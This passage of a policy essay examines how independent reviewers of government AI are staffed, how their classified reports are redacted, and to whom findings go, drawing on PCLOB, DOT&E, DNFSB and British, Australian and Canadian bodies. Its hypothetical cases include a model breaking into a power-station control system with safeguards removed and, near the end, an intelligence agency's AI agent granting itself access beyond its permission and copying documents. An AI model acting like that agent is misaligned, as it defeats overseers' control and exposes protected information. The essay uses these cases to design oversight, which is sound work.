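Reviewers can avoid much of the delay by borrowing people who already have clearances. PCLOB's statute lets other agencies lend it employees free of charge. Borrowed staff also know how an agency works, including which office keeps the logs and which files an outsider would not think to request. The taskforce that helps CAISI test models draws on specialists from other agencies for similar reasons.

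The careers of staff on loan, however, usually depend on the agency they came from. The hypothetical reviewer of the defence ministry's model had one cleared engineer, on loan from the ministry. If the engineer finds that the model misses urgent reports, he may be criticising a purchase by the manager who will decide his next promotion. Even if he is scrupulously fair, he may hesitate to suggest another month of tests.

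His agency can also take him back. Hegseth's order returned the armed services' civilians to them immediately and let the services decide which of the posts to keep. The order also put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge of DOT&E, which reviews weapons for the Navy and the other services. Quade knew the work well, and the results published under his name were unflattering. But for about ten months, until a Senate-confirmed director took over in March 2026, the office had a temporary head from one of the services it reviews.

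A reviewer can reduce conflicts of interest among staff borrowed from an agency by keeping them away from that agency's programmes. Loans should last for a fixed period, and the reviewer should write the appraisals that count towards promotion. The agency could still punish borrowed staff informally after they return, so permanent staff should make the final judgements.

### Staff from AI companies

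People who have built frontier models know things few civil servants do, such as where to look for a model's hidden abilities or which test results look too good. UK AISI has recruited senior technical leaders who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The American institute's first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had also worked at OpenAI. Without such people, a government laboratory might have to rely on the developer to explain its own model.

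Reviewers may also hold shares in a company they test, have friends there, or hope to return. US criminal law bars federal employees from working on a matter that would affect their own finances, or the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with, unless they get a waiver. A US ethics rule also generally keeps them off matters involving a former employer for a year. Former federal employees can never represent a company before federal officials on a specific matter they personally worked on in government, but they can usually work for the company and advise it in private.

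Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company to join a government testing body. She sells her shares, and a rule bars her from working on her former employer's models for a year. By then the company may have replaced most of the models she knew, so the rule protects the independence of the tests but wastes some of her expertise. She could test a rival's models in the meantime. But if she had kept her shares, a harsh finding about the rival might increase their value, so the testing body needs to know about all her financial interests in the industry.

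Longer cooling-off periods would make conflicts of interest rarer but shrink an already small pool of experts. The reviewer can compromise by letting a former employee explain how a model works while someone without ties to the company designs the tests and signs the findings. If the reviewer publishes the conflicts it has managed, readers can judge the arrangement, although secrecy rules may prevent it from naming some of the staff.

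Contractors need separate rules. Federal law bars DOT&E from using a contractor for advice on testing a major weapon if the contractor helped to develop, build or test that weapon for the armed services. The director can make an exception by finding in writing that the contractor can be impartial. A similar rule could cover firms that advise AI companies and also want to audit them. Another model is the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that supplies the government with experts and sells no weapons. Its weakness is that the government can halt its contract work, as happened after Hegseth's order.

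### Who decides how many people are enough

When Hegseth cut DOT&E, its statute already required it to have "sufficient professional staff". The law set no number, so he could argue that 30 civilians were enough for the office's statutory duties. Another law forbids the Defense Secretary to reduce the planned civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis of the effects (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). GAO's *DOD Civilians* found that parts of the department had not consistently done this analysis for earlier cuts and may not have done it for cuts since January 2025.

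Congress tried to protect the office afterwards. The defence act for 2026 requires the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out her duties, and to provide for outside research support. Legislators approved a spending deal with $336 million for Pentagon testing, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to a news report on ArcaMax. That sum covers more than DOT&E, so it is unclear how much the office gained. Congress also asked for a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026.

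Even with enough money, an office cannot replace lost staff if the department controls the number of posts. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the director has enough authority over the office's staffing and the rank of its leaders. PCLOB's chair has more freedom on paper, because the statute lets the chair hire staff outside the usual civil service rules. That would help an AI reviewer compete with companies for engineers, if it could also pay them enough.

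A minister cannot dismiss Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner without Parliament's agreement, but could leave the commissioner short of staff. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary must consult the commissioner about staff, equipment and offices, and then provides what the Home Secretary considers necessary. The Treasury must approve the number of staff.

A legislature could instead have the reviewer send its own budget estimate directly to the committee that approves the money, and set a minimum number of staff in law. Members could easily check the number, but the law would also have to specify the skills required. Otherwise, a department could meet the minimum with generalists when the reviewer needs AI engineers.

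## Who edits the report and what the public sees

A reviewer's report will often contain classified information, so someone has to decide how much of it the public can read. The executive usually has a large part in that decision, and sometimes the official who makes it works for the agency that the report criticizes.

### From draft to publication

A reviewer usually writes a full draft on a secure network, then sends it to the agencies whose information it contains. The agencies comment on it and mark the passages they consider classified. Franklin and King (2018), in *Strategies for Engagement Between Civil Society and Intelligence Oversight Bodies*, studied reviewers of surveillance in eight countries and found that all had to send their reports back for this check. Franklin had been PCLOB's executive director and was later one of the members Trump dismissed.

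This step makes sense because a reviewer can reveal a secret without knowing it. Suppose an AI safety reviewer writes that a model often misreads messages in a certain dialect. She may not know that the agency gets messages in that dialect from only one tapped cable, so a foreign government could learn from her sentence which cable to stop using.

The officials who check the draft for secrets may also be reading criticism of their own work. They can mix objections about secrecy with complaints about accuracy and tone. A reviewer who needs their agreement may then accept a milder sentence to keep an important number. For audits of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. A reviewer of classified systems could ask for factual corrections and security objections in separate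 documents, and ignore any other comments.

The two sides then negotiate. The reviewer can often keep a point in the public report by making it less specific, for example by writing "a foreign partner" instead of naming the country. Whatever she cannot keep goes into a separate version or an annex for readers with security clearance. IPCO (2018), the office of Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, put techniques and operational matters in a confidential annex to its first annual report.

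According to Franklin and King, the Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office, one of the offices that IPCO replaced, stopped writing a secret report and then cutting it. Instead, its staff left classified material out from the beginning so that the government could release the report immediately. They also kept a list of things that campaigners wanted to know, and found that many had never been secret but that nobody in the office had realised outsiders were interested in them.

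This method works less well when the main finding depends on a secret, as it often would in a classified test of an AI model. But the reviewer could still use it for other parts of the report, such as which version of the model she tested, how long she had and what access she was refused.

Reviewers also differ in how hard they push for publication. Most of the reviewers Franklin and King studied had considerable freedom to decide what to include, but some thought informing the public was the agencies' job. The German parliament's inquiry into surveillance, which followed the 2013 leaks by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, published more than 2,000 pages, including detailed descriptions of how agencies intercept undersea cables. A small reviewing office has less political weight than a parliament, but the German report suggests many reviewers could publish more technical detail than they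 do.

### Four sets of rules

PCLOB's statute, in GovInfo's *Title 42*, requires the board to publish its reports as far as the protection of classified information and other laws allow. Its reports to Congress and the president must be unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex where necessary. The statute doesn't specify who checks a draft for secrets, how long the check can take, or whether the board must mark its cuts. In practice the agencies decide whether to declassify their own information, so the board can publish only what they release.

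Under the *Oversight arrangements* part of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the commissioner sends an annual report to the Prime Minister, who must publish it and lay it before Parliament. After consulting the commissioner, the Prime Minister can leave out any part that would harm national security, the fight against serious crime, the country's economic well-being, or the work of the public bodies under review. The Prime Minister can also leave out anything whose publication would be "contrary to the public interest", which could cover almost any embarrassing passage. The Prime Minister must tell Parliament whether anything was left out, but doesn't have to say what it was or why.

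The British rules are stricter for reports other than the commissioner's annual one. He can send the Prime Minister a report on his own initiative, but the act lets him publish it only if the Prime Minister asks him to. If he discovered that an intelligence agency was misusing an AI model, he might have to wait for his next annual report to tell the public.

Australia's monitor writes the public version of the annual report. Under the act as published in the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), the monitor decides whether the report contains protected information and, if so, prepares a second version without it. The monitor may consult ministers about this but doesn't have to. The Attorney-General must then present the public version to Parliament and has no power under the reporting provisions to cut it further.

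The Australian monitor must still leave out anything that "might" prejudice national security or foreign relations, and anything taken from a document prepared for a cabinet meeting, however harmless. The act doesn't require a note telling readers that something is missing, though they could work it out from the title of at least one report, the "Declassified Annual Report" of December 2012 (cited in Blackbourn, 2017).

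The Australian Parliament has since amended the act. The December 2025 version of the *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (2010), on the Federal Register of Legislation, has new sections on special reports and reports of statutory reviews.

The *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 2017) requires Canada's Committee of Parliamentarians to send its reports to the Prime Minister. After consulting the committee's chair, the Prime Minister can order the committee to submit a revised version without information that would harm national security, defence or international relations, or that is legally privileged. The committee must label this version as revised and state the extent of the changes and the reasons for them.

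The committee's chair told Canada's House of Commons in 2021 that the Prime Minister has no other grounds for removing information and cannot remove it for being embarrassing (openparliament.ca). This power is narrower than the British Prime Minister's, but the public still has to trust the Canadian Prime Minister to use it properly.

| Reviewer | Who decides on cuts | Is the reviewer consulted? | Must readers learn of a cut? | Must they learn why? |
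|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCLOB | Agencies decide what to declassify; the board publishes | No rule in its statute | No | No |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner (annual report) | Prime Minister | Yes | Yes, but not where or how much | No |
| Australian monitor (2021 text) | The monitor, who may consult ministers | The monitor decides | No | No |
| Canadian committee | Prime Minister | Yes, through the chair | Yes, including the extent | Yes |

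Australia gives its reviewer the most control over the public version, and Canada gives readers the most information about what was removed. Combining the two rules would work well for an AI safety reviewer, who could write the public version herself and explain each cut.

Canada's rule also has an exception. If the committee writes a special report and announces that it will prepare a summary, the special report is not presented to Parliament and the summary goes into the annual report. This lets the committee say something in public about a very sensitive subject, but the summary does not mark where it leaves out material from the full report.

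### The XKeyscore report

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviewed XKeyscore, a tool that NSA analysts use to search internet data the agency has collected, but its report stayed classified. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* notes that critics, including board member Travis LeBlanc, faulted PCLOB for not seeking to declassify the report. LeBlanc later sued over his dismissal.

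The disagreement is about what the board's duty to publish requires. On a narrow reading, PCLOB must publish whatever is already unclassified but need not ask the NSA to declassify more. This fits the statute's wording fairly well, because Congress made the duty subject to the protection of classified information. On a broader reading, publishing to "the greatest extent" includes asking the NSA whether each passage still needs to be secret. The board cannot declassify the NSA's information itself, and the agency does not have to reconsider the classification unless the board asks.

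Even a short public version of the board's XKeyscore report could have told people whether the board thought the NSA had adequate safeguards. Snowden's leaks had already made XKeyscore famous, so the government could not have been protecting the tool's existence. The board had some excuse for not asking for one, since it had a small staff and months of negotiation might have produced only a few vague pages.

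Even the unclassified parts of a report can be kept from the public. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, filed a freedom of information request for a PCLOB report on how the government handles personal information collected through surveillance. Significant portions of that report were unclassified, but the public couldn't read them. A law for AI reviewers should therefore require them to publish the unclassified parts of their reports by a fixed date, even while officials are still arguing about the rest.

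Just Security proposes that an oversight body for national security AI should have to seek declassification of its reports. It would ask agencies to release information in the public interest and challenge them when it thought they had classified too much. This would take few resources. An agency could still refuse, but it would have to make a decision. The reviewer could also publish a yearly count of its requests and the agencies' refusals. Canada's committee already has to report how many times ministers refused to give it information, so a similar count for declassification should be possible without revealing any secrets.

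### Taking old reports down

CAISSI stopped publishing new reports on models in 2026. By August, the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's public reports from the office's website, including some that had been available for years, according to Military Times. Readers now need a common access card, which the Defense Department issues to its own personnel and some contractors. Military Times notes that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports to Congress online.

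A defence official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

The concern is plausible. Suppose a test report mentions that a ship's radar often fails in heavy rain, a budget document shows that the repair will not be ready until 2028, and a press release names the four ships waiting for it. None of these facts is secret, but an enemy who combines them can learn which ships to approach in a storm and how long the weakness will last. A human analyst could always have made this connection, but an AI system can look for thousands like it in a few hours.

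American classification rules already allow for this problem. An executive order from 2009 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts do not. But officials have to identify what the collection reveals, so a general worry about AI is not enough.

The official's reason is stronger for future reports than for old ones. Foreign intelligence services have had years to download the old reports, so removing them now mostly affects researchers, journalists and voters. The reason is also stronger for some passages than for others. The conditions in which a radar fails could help an enemy, but a finding that the radar "is not effective" helps much less and is what taxpayers most need to know. The Pentagon restricted both to people with a common access card, which is an odd way to protect dangerous information because the card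 is not a security clearance and a very large number of people have one.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument has no natural limit, because almost any fact about a weapon or an AI system could help someone who has enough other facts. If officials accept the argument without further evidence, they could use it to withhold from the public every finding about a model that the armed forces use.

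The Pentagon could test the claim. Its analysts could give a capable AI model the budget documents, press releases and other material that would remain public, and ask it to list a weapon's weaknesses. They could then add the DOT&E reports and ask again. If the second list were much more useful to an enemy, the analysts could find out which passages made the difference and remove only those. A cleared reviewer outside the department could check the result without publishing it.

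Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth in August, asking for an explanation by the 26th. They argued that public reports help get serious defects fixed before service members are hurt. Other critics see the removal, which followed cuts to the office's staff the year before, as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight. The timing gives them some reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the official's explanation was insincere.

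An executive can also weaken a report without taking it down. PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* page now has a notice declaring "inoperative and discontinued" any portion of its "historical documents" that conflicts with any order or directive issued since 20 January 2025. The notice names two of these orders, on diversity programmes and on gender, but doesn't identify the affected passages. This may be standard wording, and it makes little sense when applied to a finding about what an agency did in 2014. But readers have no easy way to tell which recommendations the board still stands behind.

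### One finding in four versions

What the public learns depends heavily on which parts of the report are cut. In an invented example, a reviewer gives an AI model the classified task of breaking into a power station's control system. With its safeguards removed, the model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, compared with 1 of 20 for the previous model.

| Version | What it says | What a reader can check |
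|---|---|---|
| Full, for cleared readers | With safeguards removed, the model broke into control system K in 6 of 20 attempts of four hours each. Five of the successes used a flaw that the manufacturer has not fixed. The previous model succeeded in 1 of 20. | Whether the task was realistic, whether the successes were real, and all the arithmetic |
| Target removed | With safeguards removed, the model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts of four hours each at a classified cyber task. The previous model succeeded in 1 of 20. We removed details that identify the target and its flaws. | The success rate, how uncertain it is, and the comparison with the previous model |
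| Numbers removed | The model sometimes succeeded at a classified cyber task and did better than the previous model. | Almost nothing, though the reader learns that a test took place and which model did better |
| Conclusion only | The model's cyber risk is acceptable with the planned safeguards. | Only who signed it |

A reader can still work out a lot from the results when the target is removed. Six successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 52 per cent. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Even at the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 54 per cent.

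The reader can also see that the comparison with the previous model is less certain than it looks. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 9 per cent of such tests. The new model is probably better, but a careful reader would want more attempts before relying on that.

Removing the numbers removes all of this information. "Sometimes" could mean 1 attempt in 20 or 10 in 20, and "did better" sounds like a settled fact. Publishing only the conclusion is worse, because the conclusion combines a measurement with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The conclusion also relies on safeguards that were switched off during the test, so a reader might wrongly assume the reviewer had tested them.

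Removing the target and its flaws from the report protects what an attacker would most want to know. Also removing the numbers adds much less protection, because "6 of 20" is not very useful to someone who doesn't know the task. If exact scores for several models would still help a thief, the reviewer could publish a band, such as "between a quarter and a half of attempts". The public would still learn far more from that than from "sometimes".

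Every version of the report should also include the test date and the exact model version. These details are rarely secret, and without them a reader can't tell whether the finding applies to the model now in use.

### Making the cuts easier to judge

The note about removed details in the second version is the kind of explanation Canada's law requires. British law has a similar rule outside national security. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, the Treasury must publish reports of certain inquiries into financial regulation in full, except for material it can withhold on specified grounds. If it withholds anything, it must give Parliament a public statement of its reasons. Parliament could ask for the same kind of statement from a Prime Minister who cuts a report on surveillance or AI.

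The reason given for a cut can itself reveal a secret. A note explaining that a cut protects a source in a foreign finance ministry would endanger that source. It is safer to give a category, such as "identifies a target", but the category has to be narrow enough to be informative. "National security" would fit every cut in a classified report, including one that an official made to avoid embarrassment. American rules forbid classifying information for that purpose, but an outside reader can't tell when someone has broken them.

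A report can also be out of date before anyone reads it, and deadlines would help with that. Canada's Prime Minister must present the committee's report to Parliament within 30 sitting days. Since Parliament is normally on break from late June to mid-September, a report submitted in June could stay private until about November. Australia has a better rule. According to the *Annual Reports* page on the INSLM's website, the limit there is 15 sitting days or 30 calendar days, whichever comes first, so a long break does not extend it.

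Britain's act doesn't set a number of days for writing or publishing the commissioner's annual report. IPCO sent its report on 2017 to the Prime Minister in December 2018. Some of that delay is understandable, because the report also covered the work of three offices that IPCO had just replaced. But a similar delay would make a report on AI much less useful.

Deciding what should happen when an agency misses its deadline is harder. If the reviewer could then publish everything, a slow official might cause the release of a real secret, but the deadline would be useless if missing it had no consequence. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to publish everything the agency has not disputed, list the remaining disputes, and add the other passages as the two sides settle them. The agency could still protect a secret, but it couldn't delay the whole report by disputing one paragraph.

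Legislators with an unredacted copy could compare it with the public version and notice if officials had cut something merely because it was embarrassing. PCLOB's classified annexes go to congressional committees for this purpose. In Britain, the Prime Minister must send Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee the relevant part of some of the commissioner's reports, if the committee knew about the investigation beforehand. Legislators who find an unjustified cut can object in public without revealing the passage, although voters may not know whether to believe them, especially if the legislators disagree along party lines.

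The reviewer could also tell readers whether the cuts make the published report misleading. The closest existing practice in AI is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, although these involve company secrets rather than classified information. METR also comments as an outsider on a report Anthropic wrote, whereas a classified reviewer usually wrote the report herself and so knows exactly what the executive removed and how much it mattered.

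For the power station test, the reviewer might add one sentence to the version without numbers: "The figures we removed would make most readers more concerned." This gives attackers no figures but stops the public from assuming that "sometimes" means "hardly ever". She would need a legal right to publish the sentence, because an agency that wanted the less alarming version would have a reason to call the warning classified too.

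Some reviewers will find it awkward to criticize cuts they agreed to during a long negotiation. The law could require every redacted report to include a statement from the reviewer about the cuts, so that writing one would not look like a protest. It could also have the reviewer choose between fixed wordings, such as "the cuts do not change the main finding" and "the cuts make the risk look smaller than we found it". A second person with security clearance who took no part in the negotiation, such as a retired judge, could check the choice. The judge could compare the full and redacted reports, but would probably need an engineer's help to see why changing "30 per cent" to "sometimes" matters.

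## Who receives the findings and who must answer them

The public often sees only a redacted report, so whether a fault gets fixed depends mostly on the people who receive the full version. The reporting line determines who they are, and in some cases the law requires them to reply.

### Four reporting lines

A reviewer can report to the head of the department under review, to the president or prime minister, to the legislature, or to two of these at once.

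| Who receives the finding | Example | Who can delay it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the reviewed department | UK terrorism reviewer, who reports to the Home Secretary | The head, and the officials who brief the head | The head, who can switch a system off the same day |
| President or prime minister | UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The leader's staff, and a department that asks to comment first | The leader, who can overrule the department |
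| Legislature | GAO | Agencies that check the draft for secrets, and committee chairs who control the agenda | Legislators, through hearings, budgets and new laws |
| Two at once | DOT&E, which reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress | Either recipient can be slow, but neither can hide the finding from the other | The department head first, and the legislature if the head does nothing |

The head of the department can act fastest on a reviewer's findings but may also have approved the system under review. According to Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, President Biden issued a memorandum in October 2024 directing AI oversight staff in national security agencies to report each year to the heads of their own agencies. She suggests that Congress also make such staff answerable to its committees.

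A president can overrule a department head but may also want the system to succeed, especially after telling agencies, as Trump did, to make advanced models widely available to their staff.

A legislature is outside the executive, but it needs to know what to ask about. Patel reviews a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, who proposes that agencies notify Congress of certain uses of AI, much as they do for covert action. Patel thinks this would be an improvement, but she points out that such notices depend on separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. Congress would have to decide which of the system's decisions or errors are worth a notice, and she doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate what they receive.

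### The duty to accept or reject

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) cannot order the Energy Department to do anything, but the Secretary of Energy must answer its formal recommendations. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2286c* sets out the procedure:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version, so that he can comment.
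2. It sends him the final recommendation and publishes it.
3. Within 45 days of publication, he must say in writing which parts he accepts or rejects, and publish his response. The board can give him up to 45 more days.
4. If he rejects any part, the board reaffirms or revises its recommendation. He then has 30 days to make a final decision, which he must publish with his reasons and send to committees in both chambers of Congress.
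5. He has 90 days to produce a plan for whatever he accepts, or 135 if he explains the delay to Congress. He should then carry out the plan within a year or tell Congress why he hasn't.

If the Secretary accepts everything, the plan could arrive about 165 days after the draft, or 255 with both extensions. He can start work sooner, but an agency could replace an AI model before the plan for fixing it was due. A reviewer of AI would need a similar procedure with much shorter deadlines.

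GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that Congress designed these steps to make the board's advice hard to dismiss. The Secretary can still reject a recommendation because it costs too much. Malone's *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* reports that Allison Bawden, a GAO director, called that an acceptable approach. But the Secretary has to give reasons, and Congress can judge whether the saving was worth the risk.

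In 2010 and 2011 the board's staff confirmed whistleblowers' warnings about the design of a waste treatment plant at the Hanford nuclear site, and Malone reports that the board's intervention led to design changes. Congress also held hearings, so the board's procedure probably wasn't the only cause.

The department rejected a recommendation from the board about the tritium facilities at Savannah River. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the board was worried about the dose nearby workers could receive in a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake. In 2023 the board instead asked for an annual report on the department's safety improvements there. Such reporting requirements can cover classified information under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2286b*.

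The report due in April 2026 was one of at least five reporting requirements that the department missed in the first half of the year, as DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July. The department also delivered none of the outstanding work it had promised in response to earlier recommendations. The law requires the Secretary to report but sets no penalty for failing to do so.

The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on the department's dealings with the board. The Department of Energy (2026) reported in May that it had given the board over 3,000 documents and completed responses to 13 reporting requirements in the year to September 2025. That period ended before the eight explicit denials that the board reported for the first half of 2026, so the department's more favorable account does not necessarily contradict the board's. Congress could more easily compare the two accounts if they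 covered the same period.

Telling Congress had not solved the access problem by late November. The public was also learning less, because the board had stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

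### Replies in Britain

Britain's terrorism reviewer sends his annual report to the Home Secretary, who must formally present it to Parliament. The Terrorism Act 2006 sets no fixed deadline for doing so and does not require the government to reply, though by custom it usually does.

The *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025) is a recent example. The terrorism reviewer examined how the government was using newer powers, including parts of the National Security Act 2023, against threats from foreign states. The Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to him with the government's response, and the government published both documents on 16 December 2025.

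Publishing the report and the ministers' reply together makes it easy for readers to check each recommendation against the response. It also gives ministers a reason to hold an awkward report until they have decided what to say about it. A law for an AI reviewer could set one deadline for presenting the report and a later one for answering it, so that a slow reply would not delay the report.

### PCLOB and DOT&E

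PCLOB's statute requires it to report at least twice a year to the president and several committees of Congress. The board must list any proposal that the government went ahead with against its advice. Congress can use the list to decide what to examine, but no agency has to explain why it ignored the advice. The board has sometimes followed up itself, publishing assessments in 2015 and 2016 of what the government had done about the 22 recommendations in its two main surveillance reports.

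One of those recommendations, made in January 2014, was to end the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The programme continued until Congress banned bulk collection in June 2015. Snowden's leaks and a court ruling also influenced Congress, so it is hard to say how much the board's advice contributed. But a report sent only to the NSA's director could not have helped legislators.

DOT&E's director can give her views to the Defense Secretary without any other official's approval. She sends her annual report to him and to Congress at the same time. He can add comments, but the statute gives him no power to approve the report before Congress receives it.

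The Pentagon cannot make the final decision to put a major weapon into full production until the Secretary and the defence committees have DOT&E's report on its operational tests. The Secretary can still approve production if the report is damning, but can't later claim to have been unaware of its findings.

This rule could work for AI, but agencies often expand their use of a model gradually, so there may be no single decision like the one to start full production. The law would have to specify which event requires a report, such as the first time an agency connects a model to a classified network, and which later updates require a new one.

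### Urgent findings

US inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct from inside federal agencies, can use a "seven-day letter" to report findings too urgent for an annual report. An inspector general who discovers a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem in the agency's programmes must report it to the agency's head immediately. The head must then send the report, with any comments, to the relevant committees of Congress within seven calendar days.

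Inspectors general rarely use these letters, partly because the threat of one can be enough. In 2019 the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency sent one because the agency's chief of staff refused to give investigators information. An AI safety reviewer could send a similar letter when an agency withholds logs.

The route still depends on the agency's head. A related procedure, for urgent complaints from intelligence employees, also has a seven-day limit. In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence. The director held it back, and Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, without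 revealing its contents, and they received it about 30 days after he had sent it to the director. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

If a DNFSB recommendation concerns an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety, the board skips the 30-day draft stage and sends it to the president as well as the Secretary, and the president makes the decision. Under the U.S. Code, the board must then publish the recommendation and send it to Congress. The board cannot publish classified information, but this restriction applies only to publication, so the committees should still receive everything.

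This route requires a formal recommendation, which the board apparently lost the power to make in early 2026, after a year without a quorum. The board could still warn the Secretary by letter. The term of its only remaining member, Patricia Lee, ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

None of the main AI testing bodies is known to have an urgent procedure for getting warnings to legislators. UK AISI can warn ministers, and CAISI reportedly has an informal line to the White House, but no law requires anyone to pass a warning on to legislators. The unpublished American framework for reviewing models could contain such a procedure, but Congress would struggle to enforce it without having seen it.

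The Commerce Department and the NSA have inspectors general, who could send a seven-day letter if their own agency misused a model. The letter is less suited to a tester's finding that a company's model is dangerous, because the problem may not be in the agency's programmes.

### An AI agent outside its authority

In a hypothetical example, a US intelligence agency uses an AI agent to organise files on a classified network. The agent has permission to read one project's files. A reviewer checks the logs of 2,000 sessions and finds that in 14 of them the agent gave itself access to other projects and copied documents. The agency runs 300 sessions a day, so at that rate this happens about twice a day.

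The table shows what happens to the finding under two reporting lines. In the first, the reviewer is an AI oversight official who reports only to the agency's head. In the second, she works for the agency's inspector general, who sends a seven-day letter.

| Time | Report to the agency's head only | Seven-day letter |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The official sends the finding. **It could stop here** if the head's staff ask for more evidence before showing it to the head. | The inspector general sends the finding. **It could stop here** if he decides that 14 sessions are not "particularly serious". |
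| Day 2 | The agency's engineers blame a faulty setting and say they have fixed it. **It could stop here** if the head believes them without a new test. | The engineers say the same, but the head knows that Congress will read the explanation. |
| Day 7 | The head has no deadline. **It could stop here** for months. | The head must send the letter to the committees. **It could stop here** if the agency's lawyers say the rule doesn't apply. |
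| After day 7 | Nobody outside the agency knows there is a question to ask. | The committees can question the head. **It could stop here** if the chair isn't interested or the staff don't understand the logs. |

The second line is better because the head knows that others will see the finding. But it doesn't stop the agent. If the agency leaves it running for the seven days, the agent will probably exceed its authority about 15 more times.

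The head may have a good reason to keep the agent running, for example if analysts need it for a live operation, and blocking its ability to change permissions might be enough. Either line would benefit from a duty to decide within 24 hours whether to stop the agent, restrict it or leave it alone, and to record the reasons. The reviewer and the committees could later judge that decision.

### Legislators who cannot speak

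Reporting to legislators is less useful when they can't discuss what they have read. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or outside experts. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope as proof that he had objected. A legislator who received a secret report on an AI model's behaviour might likewise need expert help to evaluate it and be barred from seeking that help.

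Senator Ron Wyden knew in 2011 how the government was interpreting its power to collect records, but he could only warn the Senate that the public would be stunned and angry to learn of it. Voters could not tell what he meant until Snowden's leaks two years later.

The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, though their own chamber can punish them for revealing secrets. Members of Canada's Committee of Parliamentarians have less protection, because they cannot rely on parliamentary privilege if prosecuted for disclosing classified information.

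Legislators have more options when the subject is public. In August 2026 the Energy Department revised 46 directives for its laboratories and nuclear sites and cancelled four others. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in November, legislators asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate who influenced the changes and how they affect safety. They also asked for a briefing on the investigation plan within 30 days. They could explain their concerns in detail because the department had announced the changes.

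To handle a classified AI finding, the committee needs some staff with both clearances and technical knowledge, and the reviewer should brief them in person. She could also give members a few sentences that officials have cleared for public use. A sentence such as "The agency has not answered an urgent finding about an AI system since March" reveals very little to an adversary but gives journalists and voters something to ask about.

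### Advice or the power to stop a system

A reviewer with only advisory powers can fail even when everyone receives her report. The Energy Department's conduct in 2026 suggests that a duty to answer works only if the department takes it seriously or Congress is willing to enforce it.

In the example of the AI agent, a reviewer who could halt the system would prevent most of the 15 further incidents, but she would also be responsible for the consequences of halting it. If analysts missed an attack while the agent was off, people would reasonably ask whether she had known about the operation and how she had weighed it. She would need much more information about the agency's work, but officials might share less with someone who could shut down the agent.

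Her later reviews could suffer too. Suppose she examines the agent and allows it to continue, and a month later it leaks documents. The investigation would have to consider whether she made a mistake, so she should not lead it. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a similar difficulty. Judges in his office approve surveillance warrants, and its inspectors later check how agencies used them, so the office may have to report that one of its own judges should have refused a warrant.

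Congress avoided this problem with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The board must review the design of new nuclear facilities, but the U.S. Code prevents its action or inaction from delaying construction. The Secretary of Energy therefore remains responsible for the decision to build. But the Secretary might answer the board's concerns only after building the facility, when changes cost more.

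In the United States, giving the reviewer power to halt systems would also make it harder to protect the reviewer from dismissal. For most findings, it is probably better for the reviewer to give advice that the agency must answer in writing by a short deadline. This leaves responsibility with the agency and lets the reviewer criticise the result freely.

A binding power is easiest to justify when a system is causing harm now and a pause would do little damage. The reviewer could be allowed to pause the system for 72 hours, and the agency's head could restart it at any time by signing a written decision and sending it to the legislature. The reviewer would still influence what happens in the first few hours, so someone else should examine her role afterwards. But the agency could no longer leave the system running by failing to reply.

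## Proposals for an independent reviewer of AI

The main proposals would put a reviewer of AI on a board in the executive branch, in an office that answers to Congress, in a private auditing firm, or in an existing testing institute backed by a new statute. Each arrangement protects the reviewer from some kinds of pressure and exposes them to others.

### A board modelled on PCLOB

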